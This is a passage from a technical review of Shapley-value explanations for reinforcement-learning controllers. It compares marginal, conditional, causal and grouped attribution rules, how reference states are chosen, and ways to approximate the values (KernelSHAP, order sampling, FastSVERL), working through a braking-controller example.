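Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive general formulas for a duplicated variable, and these give the same numbers. They object that someone has to decide which variables count as players, and that this decision changes the explanation even for two models that are effectively the same. In their example, two fairness audits of one model would report different figures if only one audit included a harmless variable that perfectly tracks a sensitive one.

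### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. They distinguish a quantity in the world, such as the true distance to an obstacle, from the number a program receives as input. Distance and speed may affect each other in the world, but the program's inputs simply cause its output, and an engineer can set one input without changing the others. Setting an input this way leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, which is the distribution the marginal formula uses. The formula therefore requires no knowledge of the causal relations outside the program.

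Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an approximation, assuming that inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal rule is the right quantity, and that estimating conditional expectations more accurately makes SHAP worse. Their example is the function *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, where the two binary inputs are always equal and each value occurs half the time. When both are 1, the conditional rule gives the unused input a Shapley value of ¼, half of the total. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows the same effect in a linear model, where a variable with a coefficient of zero gets as much credit under the conditional rule as the variable it is correlated with.

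The unread sensor can get a non-zero value without violating the nullity axiom, because the axiom gives zero only to a player who adds nothing to the game *v*, and the sensor does add something to the conditional game. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) therefore states a separate requirement, called Dummy, that a variable the model does not use must get zero. Marginal values satisfy Dummy, but conditional values do not. In the paper's example, a model of diabetes progression used only three of ten variables, yet the other seven still had non-zero conditional values. Both kinds of value are Shapley values, but of different games, so the uniqueness theorem cannot determine which game to use.

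Sundararajan and Najmi also raise a practical problem that matters a good deal for controllers. The conditional rule needs visited states that match the known values, and a speed recorded to several decimal places may never occur twice. If every reading in the explained state is unique in the log, the first variable revealed identifies the state completely and is assigned all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every variable the same Shapley value, whatever the policy does. They produced this result by adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data. They could avoid it by counting nearby readings as matches, but different definitions of "nearby" gave different Shapley values, and they found no clear way to choose a definition.

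### The case for conditional values

The usual argument against the marginal rule is that it creates hybrid states, which mix values that may be impossible together. Suppose a controller observes distance, closing speed and time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. Engineers often add derived variables like this one. The marginal rule will combine a distance of 10 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second with a time to collision of 30 seconds, when the true figure is half a second. Such an input never occurs in real driving data, so a neural network trained on that data may respond to it arbitrarily.

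Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a garbage-in, garbage-out problem and tested how much harm it does. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 readings each. In 99% of the points, all the readings were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five readings were copies of the opposite value. They trained a detector that identified these outliers perfectly, then checked whether the five deviant readings got the five largest Shapley values. The marginal values failed this check in a quarter of cases with almost no noise, and in two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values failed far less often at every noise level. They traced the failures to the hybrids, because mixing readings from ordinary points produced combinations that the detector classed as outliers.

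A defender of marginal values can answer that they correctly describe how the detector responds to those hybrids. They don't describe how the outliers came about, which is a fact about the data. But the wrong five readings don't help an engineer who wants to know why a reading looked abnormal.

Frye and colleagues also show that marginal values can hide what a model depends on. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, yet its overall marginal value for sex was zero. It could get much the same information from other variables. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

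The two-sensor vehicle shows why this happens. Here are three controllers that act identically in every state the vehicle visits, because the sensors never disagree:

| The controller brakes if the vehicle is fast and … | First sensor | Second sensor | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first sensor reads near | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| both sensors read near | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.367 |
| either sensor reads near | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.433 |

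These are marginal values. The conditional values are 0.183, 0.183 and 0.533 in all three cases. Frye and colleagues would count the variation in the marginal values as a defect, since it comes entirely from states that do not occur. But if the second sensor fails and sticks at "far", the second controller stops braking while the other two keep braking. The marginal values reflect this kind of difference, which the conditional values cannot. A surrogate tree may likewise use a different sensor from its agent without losing any fidelity. The defect is more serious when nobody designed the controller's response to disagreeing sensors and the network's output in those states is an accident of training.

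*Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives a statistical reason for the conditional rule. If *v*(*C*) is meant to be the best guess at the model's output from the known variables alone, the conditional average is the guess with the smallest squared error. The paper extends KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's sampling method. The original method treats known and unknown variables as independent, and the paper warns that this assumption can make explanations very wrong even for a linear model. Janzing and colleagues had this work in mind when they objected to improving SHAP, so the two groups disagree about what to calculate, not about how accurate the calculation is.

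Aas and colleagues get around the shortage of matching states by estimating the conditional distributions. Frye and colleagues either do the same with a generative model or train a second model to predict *v*(*C*) directly. Both approaches avoid the collapse into equal values that Sundararajan and Najmi describe, but they make the explanation depend on an additional model, which can have errors.

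### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22". The conditional rule needs a model of how the variables relate, and it gives credit to variables that the policy never uses. The marginal rule relies on inputs outside the data, which a dishonest developer can exploit. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the hybrid inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair.

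Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that both rules are sound, but for different purposes. Marginal values are true to the model, so they suit someone who wants to know how a particular model responds to its inputs. A biologist, for example, may instead use a model to learn about the process behind the data, and conditional values suit that purpose because they are true to the data.

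Their example for marginal values is a bank that refuses loans. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's variables by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. That ranking could not have done worse, because in a linear model a variable's marginal value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the score drops when the variable is set to the average. The experiment does show that marginal values can be used to tell applicants which inputs move the bank's score.

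The example for conditional values uses health records from 25,535 people. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. The marginal Shapley value of body mass index was zero, but its conditional values were not, because it is correlated with variables in the model. They point out that conditional values could therefore help detect a model that relies on a sensitive variable through its correlates after the developers have removed it.

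An engineer tracing a fault in a controller wants to know which readings the policy responds to. In the two-sensor vehicle, conditional values would mislead the engineer into inspecting a sensor that the policy ignores. Conditional values are better for an outside observer who wants to know which readings predict that the vehicle will brake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends marginal values for debugging and conditional values for predictive importance, and it recommends that every paper reporting Shapley values name the rule it used.

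Researchers applying Shapley values to controllers have often not stated how they handle unknown variables. Beechey and colleagues noted in 2023 that the earlier studies using the SHAP package on agents had implicitly assumed that the state variables were independent.

### The closest policy that sees only some variables

In their 2025 framework, Beechey and colleagues choose the conditional rule and adapt it to controllers. They average over the steady-state distribution, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state when it follows its own policy. For a coalition *C*, they average the policy over the visited states that match the known variables, weighting each state by how often the agent is in it.

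They considered two other approaches first. One is to train a new agent for every subset of variables. Training may fail when the agent observes too few variables, and if the original agent was imperfect, the new ones may not resemble it, because they solve a different problem. The other is to replace each unknown variable with a special placeholder value, but an agent that has never encountered the placeholder won't necessarily treat it as missing information.

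In support of their own rule, Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy restricted to the known variables deviates less from the original in mean squared error. The argument is short. Take all the states that match $s_C$, and suppose the restricted policy takes action *a* with probability *g* in every one of them. The average squared gap between *g* and the original policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(a \mid S) - g)^2 \mid s_C\big] = \operatorname{Var}\big(\pi(a \mid S) \mid s_C\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[\pi(a \mid S) \mid s_C] - g\big)^2$$

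The first term does not depend on *g*, and the second is zero when *g* is the conditional average. In the braking example with only distance known, the conditional rule gives 0.25 for near states, with a mean squared error of 0.1875, while the marginal rule gives 0.5, with an error of 0.25.

Aas and colleagues use the same property for predictive models, and it has the same limit. It shows that the conditional average is the best summary of the agent for someone who sees only part of the state, but not how the agent would act if a sensor failed, since the network would still receive some number from that sensor and respond to it.

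Beechey and colleagues use the vehicle that follows road signs to show how much depends on the assumption. For the first junction, they imagine two agents that both turn right when they see the whole sign. Agent A follows the arrow and turns at random if the arrow is hidden. Agent B can work out the turn from either the arrow or the distance, and turns at random only if both are hidden.

| | Direction | Distance |
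|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The equal values of 0.25 given earlier for this junction come from the conditional rule, which in effect treats the vehicle as Agent B. But Beechey and colleagues describe the vehicle as following the arrows without using the distances. For such a policy, the marginal rule would give 0.5 to the arrows and 0 to the distances.

The paper answers the objection about unread variables by saying that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so a truly irrelevant variable is rare outside contrived examples. That is reasonable for networks but not for surrogate trees, which commonly leave several variables untested. The paper objects to the marginal rule, arguing that changes in a policy's output mean nothing when the input is a state that cannot exist, but still presents it as a legitimate alternative if the user understands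 what it assumes. It gives no worked example for continuous control because estimating the steady-state distribution there was beyond its scope.

### Grouping variables that move together

One way to ease the dispute is to treat the two distance sensors as one player. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) divides the variables into groups and computes a Shapley value for each group. Each group joins a coalition as a whole. With all copies of the distance sensor in one group, the conditional values are again 0.475 for distance and 0.425 for speed, however many copies there are.

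The analyst has to form the groups before the calculation, because adding up the two sensors' separate conditional values afterwards gives 0.367 instead of 0.475. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two procedures agree if the groups are independent of each other and the model is a sum of parts that each use one group, but the braking controller meets neither condition.

Grouping helps the marginal rule as well. The analyst now draws both sensor readings from the same visited state, so they always match, and all three controllers in the earlier table get 0.5 for distance and 0.4 for speed. The rule still produces hybrids that mix different groups, and the result no longer shows which sensor the policy reads. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping variables by what they measure or by how strongly they depend on each other, and say there is no gold standard. Two identical sensors are an easy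 case, but it is much less obvious whether distance, speed and time to collision should form one group. Doing so would leave no other group to compare them with.

### Causal Shapley values

A more ambitious remedy takes account of how the variables influence one another in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, replace the conditional average with the average after an intervention:

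$$v_{\text{causal}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\big]$$

The *do* means that someone sets the known variables to their present values, and every variable they influence adjusts. A variable can then get credit for both a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in output from the variable's own value, with the distribution of the unknown variables held fixed. The indirect effect is the change in output from shifting that distribution. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

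Heskes and colleagues think people want explanations to include indirect effects. They describe a model of bicycle rentals that takes the season and the temperature as inputs but uses only the temperature. Marginal values give identical explanations for two 13°C days, one in autumn and one in winter, even though 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Causal values give the season some credit because it influences the temperature. Conditional values do too, but unlike causal values, they would also credit a variable that only shares a cause with the temperature.

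Janzing and colleagues also reason from interventions and arrive at the marginal rule. They intervene on the program's inputs, whereas Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real-world quantities those inputs represent.

The weakness of causal values is that they need a causal structure, and a controller's variables affect each other in a loop. A near obstacle makes the controller brake, which lowers the speed. A high speed closes the gap, which shortens the distance. The braking example has the following causal values under four different assumptions about why near and fast seldom occur together:

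| Assumed structure | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause affects both | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Each affects the other | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| Distance affects speed | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| Speed affects distance | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The first row equals the marginal values, and the second equals the conditional values. The visit frequencies are the same in every row, so they cannot be used to determine which row is correct, but which variable ranks first depends on the row chosen.

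Asymmetric Shapley values, a related proposal, keep the conditional rule but count only the orders of arrival in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues correctly write that a redundant variable will get zero if it is a causal descendant of the original. If the second sensor merely relays the first, for example, three orders remain, and the second sensor adds nothing in any of them. Kumar and colleagues also write that the other values will stay as they were, but if the three orders count equally, the first sensor gets 0.367 and speed rises from 0.425 to 0.533. Heskes and colleagues also find that adding a causal link of zero strength between two variables can change their asymmetric values, although it changes nothing else.

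### A robot arm that moves a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) applies causal Shapley values to a physical controller, a neural network trained to move a lever to a target angle with a small robot arm. The network takes eight numbers as input: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs three joint movements and a fourth number that opens the gripper if it is zero or more and closes it otherwise. Only the gripper's action is discrete, and the Shapley values explain the fourth number, not the choice to open or close.

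They ran the trained network on the real arm for 15 episodes and picked three moments to explain, one each of the arm pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. For each moment they computed marginal values with KernelSHAP and causal values with an ordering based on their knowledge of the arm. The ordering starts with the target angle, followed by the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

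The two methods differed mainly in how much weight they gave the joint angles and the distances, which carry much of the same information because the joint angles determine the gripper's position. Causal values generally gave more weight to the joint angles, while marginal values gave more to the distances. While the arm was pulling, the two distances made up more than half of the marginal total for three of the four outputs. Remman and colleagues find the causal version more intuitive because the network moves the joints and needs their positions.

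The result for the grasping moment is less intuitive. The lever's current angle had the lowest causal values overall, although the controller surely needs that angle to grasp the lever. Remman and colleagues call the result curious and suggest that the method attributed some of the lever angle's contribution to variables earlier in the ordering.

The software also forced them to state causal relations that they did not believe in. The target angle is independent of every other variable but still needed a place in the causal ordering. The joint angles influence the distances, and because the gripper opening was listed with the distances, the joint angles had to influence it too. Including the target angle in the ordering did no visible harm, since its Shapley values were about the same under both methods. The comparison shows that the choice of rule changes which variables appear to matter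 on a real robot, but it cannot establish which rule describes the network better, because it covers only three moments and intuition was the only standard.

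## Choosing the reference states

A Shapley value measures a change, so it depends on a starting point. For the braking controller's values of 0.5 and 0.4, the starting point was its average behaviour over all the states it visits. Those visited states are the reference states, from which the analyst draws values for the unknown variables. A different set of reference states can give different Shapley values for the same policy and removal rule. This effect is easy to trace under the marginal rule, because each reference state contributes separately.

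### One reference state at a time

A baseline is a single reference state. Suppose the baseline is far-and-fast. With nothing known, the vehicle is far and fast, and the controller does not brake. Learning that the obstacle is near makes the state near-and-fast, and the controller brakes. Learning the speed changes nothing, because the baseline is already fast. Distance therefore gets a value of 1 and speed gets 0. The same calculation for all four baselines gives:

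| Baseline | Share of visits | Braking, nothing known | Only distance known | Only speed known | Value of distance | Value of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near, fast | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| near, slow | 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| far, fast | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| far, slow | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging these values by visit frequency gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 for distance and 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 for speed, which are the marginal values. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that this works for any model. If $\phi_i(r)$ is the value of variable *i* against baseline *r*, and $p(r)$ is the share of reference states equal to *r*, then

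$$\phi_i = \sum_r p(r)\,\phi_i(r)$$

This follows because the Shapley value is linear in the game and the marginal game is a weighted average of the single-baseline games. Conditional values do not decompose this way, since the states that match the known variables change with the coalition.

The breakdown also gives a margin of error. Distance gets 1 against some reference states and 0 against others, with a standard deviation of 0.45, so an estimate of its value from 100 randomly sampled reference states has a standard error of about 0.045. Merrick and Taly recommend reporting confidence intervals calculated from this spread.

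### How the reference set poses the question

Merrick and Taly interpret Shapley values as contrasts between the explained input and the reference inputs. Kumar and colleagues connect this to a review of social science research by Miller, which found that people usually explain an event by contrasting it with something else. Comparing braking with coasting, as earlier, contrasts two actions in the same state. Changing the reference set contrasts the present state with different groups of states:

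| Reference states | Question about the near-and-fast state | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| all visited states | Why is braking more likely here than usual? | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| visited states without braking | What separates this state from those where the controller does not brake? | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| visited states with a near obstacle | Given a near obstacle, why brake? | 0 | 0.75 |
| visited states with a fast vehicle | Given a fast vehicle, why brake? | 0.8 | 0 |

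Leaving out the braking states raises both Shapley values but keeps their ratio, because near-and-fast is the only braking state and contributes nothing to either variable. Restricting the set to near obstacles has a much larger effect. Distance gets 0 and speed gets 0.75, because a quarter of these states are near-and-fast and the rest are near-and-slow. The controller still needs the distance reading, but that reading is the same in the present state and all the reference states, so it cannot explain a difference in the controller's choice. Before concluding that a policy ignores a variable whose Shapley value is zero, an engineer should check that the variable varies in the reference set.

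Merrick and Taly give another example of an AND, a toy model that recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. If the reference inputs are the applicants, being male gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45, because 90% of the applicants are men. If all four combinations are equally common in the reference set, each variable gets 0.375. The braking controller's two values would also be 0.375 each against such a set. Equal weighting removes the effect of visit frequency, but Merrick and Taly warn that it can include so many irrelevant inputs that they mask the behaviour of interest.

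### Rollouts and training buffers

Rollouts, the states logged while the finished controller runs, are a good reference for explaining how a decision differs from the controller's usual behaviour. The log should cover the kind of operation the engineer cares about. For example, if the logger keeps running while the vehicle is parked with nothing nearby, and far-and-slow states come to fill 60% of the log, the Shapley values become 0.5 for distance and 0.45 for speed.

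*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) used 1,024 randomly sampled reference states to explain the choices of an industrial air compressor controller in 120 other states, and found that pressure mattered most. However, Shapley values depend on how the reference states are chosen, so a thousand states spread evenly over the possible range can give different values from a thousand taken from a log.

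An agent's own rollouts are uninformative if its action never varies in them. The agents in *ReShap* that always repeated one action had negligible Shapley values. This is correct for the logged states, where nothing changed their choice, but they might still act differently in other states. States from another agent's play would test this better.

Many training algorithms also keep a buffer of states that earlier versions of the agent visited. Suppose the braking controller drove badly while it was learning, so that its buffer contains 40% near-and-fast states, 10% near-and-slow, 40% far-and-fast and 10% far-and-slow. With this buffer as the reference, distance gets 0.45 and speed only 0.15. The problem is visible in the base value, which is now 0.4, although the finished controller brakes in only 10% of the states it visits.

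Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much accuracy is lost by using a buffer. They used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with only 53 states, so they could calculate exact answers. They trained a model to estimate, as a conditional average, the probability of each action when only some variables are known. The estimates were most accurate when the model was trained on the final agent's own states. Weighting the buffer's entries by how likely the final policy was to take the logged actions reduced the error, but not to the same level. Weighting also cannot help if the buffer lacks states that the final policy visits. A buffer is therefore mainly useful when running the controller again would be expensive or dangerous.

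### Single reference points

A single baseline takes little computation because each coalition needs only one evaluation of the policy, but the baseline is hard to choose. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the explanation.

Zero is a common default. For the braking controller, it means a stationary vehicle touching the obstacle. This is a near-and-slow state, so speed gets all the credit. In some physical models, zero is not a possible value. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) gives density and permeability as examples and recommends using their means instead.

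The mean can also be a poor choice for a controller. Suppose the distance is always either 10 metres (near) or 60 metres (far), the speed is always either 5 metres per second (slow) or 25 (fast), and the controller counts anything under 30 metres as near. The average visited state is 40 metres and 15 metres per second, which the vehicle never visits. If the controller counts speeds above 12 metres per second as fast, the average state is far-and-fast, so distance gets a Shapley value of 1 and speed gets 0. If the cutoff is 20, the average state is far-and-slow, and both get 0.5. The values differ even though the two versions of the controller act identically in every visited state. An engineer can detect this problem by moving the baseline slightly and checking whether the values jump.

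A single baseline also cannot represent how often a test in a decision tree passes, as Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) point out in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*. The baseline vehicle is either fast or slow at every speed test, even though the real vehicle is fast half the time.

A single reference state works better when it has a meaning of its own, such as a normal operating point. If the vehicle normally cruises at high speed far from obstacles, that state is a sensible baseline for asking what has changed. The Shapley values then attribute the decision to brake entirely to distance and give speed a value of zero. This is useful to an operator who wants to know what departed from normal, but it would mislead an engineer who took the zero to mean that the controller would brake at any speed.

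A set of states can also represent normal operation. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for explaining anomalies in industrial systems, uses a sample of training data that captures typical operating patterns. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) instead selects records that resemble the anomaly. Mixing similar states is less likely to produce impossible combinations of values, but variables whose values the states share get little credit, just as distance gets none when the reference states are also near an obstacle.

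### How many reference states are enough?

A long log can make the calculation slow, so analysts often shorten it by random sampling or clustering. The usual clustering method, k-means, groups similar states and replaces each group with its average, called the cluster centre.

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on six simulated control tasks, a moon lander and five robots that swim, hop, walk or run. For each task they logged ten episodes of a trained agent, which gave about 1,700 states for the lander and 10,000 for each robot. They reduced the log to between 1 and 1,000 reference states and calculated values for 1,000 other states with KernelSHAP, repeating each run five times. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the values obtained with 1,000 reference states, divided by the standard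 deviation of the actions. The curves they fitted to the results give these errors for 100 reference states:

| Task | State variables | Error with sampling | Error with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

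With sampling, the error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where *N* is the number of reference states, so quadrupling the set roughly halved the error. This is the usual rate for an average of independent draws. Clustering gave a smaller error on every task, and on most tasks its error also fell faster. Engelhardt and colleagues consider a set large enough when the error is well below the standard deviation of the Shapley values. Five states were enough on all six tasks.

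Larger reference sets slow the explanations because KernelSHAP runs the policy on hybrids made from the reference states. Explaining 1,000 states took minutes for the lander and the swimmer and hours for the three largest robots. Random sampling took a thousandth of a second or less. Clustering took tens of seconds at most, which is little compared with the explanation time, so Engelhardt and colleagues prefer clustering.

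The experiment measures how quickly the Shapley values settle as the reference set grows, but it doesn't test whether the log was the right comparison. If the log contained only near obstacles, the values would settle just as reliably, at 0 for distance and 0.75 for speed.

The actions were also continuous, such as engine thrust and joint torque. A discrete action can switch completely from one reference state to the next, so a small reference set is riskier. For the braking controller, with five randomly sampled reference states, distance ranks above speed in only 51% of samples, speed ranks above distance in 30%, and the two tie in the rest. Even with 100 reference states, speed ranks above distance in about one sample in ten.

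Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in rankings for classifiers in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They repeatedly explained the same predictions with different random sets of 100 reference rows, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. For a neural network trained on credit records with ten variables, the most important variable differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. The top three variables differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. The values themselves changed little, which suggests that an average error like the one Engelhardt and colleagues measured can miss changes in ranking.

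Hwang and colleagues also found that cluster centres can give stable but misleading results. With cluster centres, the top three variables for a decision tree on the credit data differed from those calculated with the full training set in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random sampling. They describe the cluster centres as defining a different target, so the Shapley values measure something slightly different.

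The braking controller shows how this can happen. With the distances and speeds given above, k-means with two clusters separates near states from far ones. The near centre has a speed of 10 metres per second and the far centre about 18. If the cutoff for fast is 12, distance gets 0.6 and speed 0.4, but if it is 20, distance gets 0.3 and speed 0.7. Against the full log, distance gets 0.5 and speed 0.4 in both cases. Jumps like this are only part of the explanation, because cluster centres also did badly on the credit data for neural networks, whose outputs change more smoothly.

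Software can add a further error by ignoring cluster sizes. KernelSHAP weights each cluster centre by the number of states it represents, but Hwang and colleagues note that Permutation SHAP, another common routine, weights all centres equally. When each of the braking controller's four states has its own cluster, the weighted calculation gives the correct values of 0.5 and 0.4, while the unweighted one gives 0.375 for both.

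For discrete actions, a random sample of real states is therefore safer than cluster centres. Repeating the calculation with a second sample shows whether the ranking is stable. A surrogate tree seldom needs its reference states to be sampled or clustered. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm explained three million predictions of a tree-based model against five million reference rows in under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

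## Computing the values at an affordable cost

An exact calculation for the braking controller needs at most 16 runs of the policy, because two variables form four coalitions and there are four possible reference states. Every extra variable doubles the number of coalitions. A controller with 20 variables has 1,048,576 coalitions. With 1,000 reference states, an exact explanation of a single state then takes about a billion runs, or 17 minutes at a million runs per second. With 30 variables, it would take 12 days. Extra actions add almost no computation, because each run returns the probabilities of all the actions.

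Beechey and Şimşek reached the practical limit of exact calculation with a version of Mastermind that has 15 variables and just over 100,000 states. They could explain behaviour and predictions in this game, but not outcomes, because that would require solving a separate reinforcement learning problem for every combination of a state and a coalition. Fast exact algorithms exist for trees, but a neural network with many variables needs an approximation.

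### Sampling orders of arrival

The Shapley value is an average over orders of arrival, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko already used sampling in 2010. For marginal values, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random order of the variables and a random reference state.
2. Run the policy on the reference state.
3. Overwrite the variables with their present values one at a time, in the chosen order, and run the policy after each change.
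4. Credit each variable with the change in output that followed its own overwriting.
5. Repeat with new draws and average the credits.

Each credit for an action's probability lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1. The standard error after 10,000 orders is at most 1/√10,000 = 0.01, regardless of the number of variables. With 20 variables, this takes about 200,000 policy evaluations, roughly 5,000 times fewer than the exact calculation. Scores and Q-values have no fixed range, so an engineer has to estimate the standard error from the spread of the credits.

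Even small errors in the values can change their ranking. In the braking example, the values for distance and speed differ by only 0.1. Speed ranks above distance in about 13% of runs with 100 orders, but almost never with 10,000.

### Fitting a regression over coalitions

KernelSHAP looks for the additive formula that best reproduces the coalition values. It samples coalitions, estimates *v*(*C*) for each by averaging the policy over the reference states, and chooses the numbers $\phi_i$ that minimise

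$$\sum_C w(C)\Big[v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in C}\phi_i\Big]^2, \qquad w(C) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

while requiring the $\phi_i$ to add up to *v*(*F*) − *v*(∅). The sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions. If it includes all the others, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

The braking controller has only two coalitions to fit, with equal weights. Distance alone raises the probability of braking by 0.4 and speed alone by 0.3, but the two Shapley values must add up to 0.9. The best fit adds half of the remaining 0.2 to each, which gives 0.5 and 0.4, as before.

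The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions, where the effect of a single variable is easiest to isolate. With 20 variables, a coalition of one has almost 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. KernelSHAP therefore draws coalitions in proportion to their weights instead of uniformly.

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, which improves accuracy with little extra computation. *PolySHAP* (2026) reports that it raises accuracy more than any other refinement of the sampling. The paper explains why by proving that the paired estimates equal those from a larger regression that also has a term for every pair of variables. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) points out that fitting such terms explicitly takes much more computation, which grows with the square of the number of terms.

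For outputs with a bounded range, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives a sufficient number of coalitions on the order of *n*(log *n*)⁴. For LeverageSHAP, a variant that draws coalitions from a different distribution, the order is *n*(log *n*)². Both grow far more slowly than 2ⁿ, but their constants are unknown, so they can't be used to calculate how many coalitions a particular controller needs.

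Neither approach is clearly better. *PolySHAP* cites a benchmark by Witter and colleagues in which the four most accurate methods were KernelSHAP, order sampling, LeverageSHAP and RegressionMSR. RegressionMSR fits a more flexible model, such as a set of trees, to the coalition values and then corrects for that model's errors. Order sampling has the advantage of a simple margin of error. With KernelSHAP, the engineer can instead repeat the calculation on fresh samples and compare the results.

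### Training a network to output the values

Sampling must start from scratch for every state, and all its results become obsolete when the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek therefore train networks that learn the values for all states together. Their method, FastSVERL, adapts FastSHAP, an earlier method for predictive models. It uses two learned models, shown here as they apply to explaining behaviour.

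The characteristic model estimates *v*(*C*). Its input is a state in which a placeholder outside the normal range replaces every unknown variable, and its output is a probability for each action. Training minimises the squared difference from the probability that the policy gives in the complete state:

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\big[\pi(a\mid s) - \hat v_\beta(s,a,C)\big]^2$$

States come from the agent's own operation, while actions and coalitions are drawn at random. Unlike the agent, the model is trained on states with placeholders. Many different states look the same once the placeholders are in, so the model can't match every target and learns their average instead. This means FastSVERL produces conditional values. With only "near" known, the braking model would learn to output 0.25.

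The Shapley model takes a complete state and outputs one number per variable for each action. Its loss is the KernelSHAP regression, averaged over states and actions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\Big[\hat v(s,a,C) - \hat v(s,a,\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\Big]^2$$

Here the coalitions are drawn in proportion to *w*(*C*). Nothing in this loss makes the outputs add up correctly, so a final step divides the shortfall equally among the variables:

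$$\phi_i \approx \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\pi(a\mid s) - \hat v(s,a,\emptyset) - \sum_j \hat\phi_j\Big)$$

This correction is needed even when training is perfect. For the near-and-fast state, a perfectly trained Shapley model outputs 0.15 for distance and 0.10 for speed. These should total 0.9, so the correction adds 0.325 to each, giving the conditional values of 0.475 and 0.425. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the corrected outputs are exact for every state the agent visits if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the true minimum. They have no such proof for outcomes, because the characteristic model is then itself trained by deep reinforcement learning.

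They also found a way to train the Shapley model without the characteristic model. The target becomes the policy's output in one randomly drawn state that matches the known values. Individual targets are noisy, but the noise averages out. In a small test, this halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact coalition values. The method requires matching states in the log, so unique continuous readings would again lead to equal credit for every variable. For marginal values, the method uses hybrid states instead, which are always available.

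### How accurate was FastSVERL?

Beechey and Şimşek could check the results against exact values only in small tasks. In the Mastermind version with eight variables and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour coalition values, the outcome coalition values and the outcome Shapley values. A mean squared error just below 0.01 can still mean a typical error of nearly 0.1, which for a probability would be as large as the gap between distance and speed in the braking example. Errors also accumulated, as models trained on another model's estimates were less accurate than models trained on exact values.

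The scaling experiments used grids with different numbers of dimensions. The number of training updates needed to reach a fixed loss grew roughly polynomially with the number of states. With the number of states held constant, adding variables made little difference.

They then trained the behaviour models on much larger versions of Mastermind, with these averages over ten runs:

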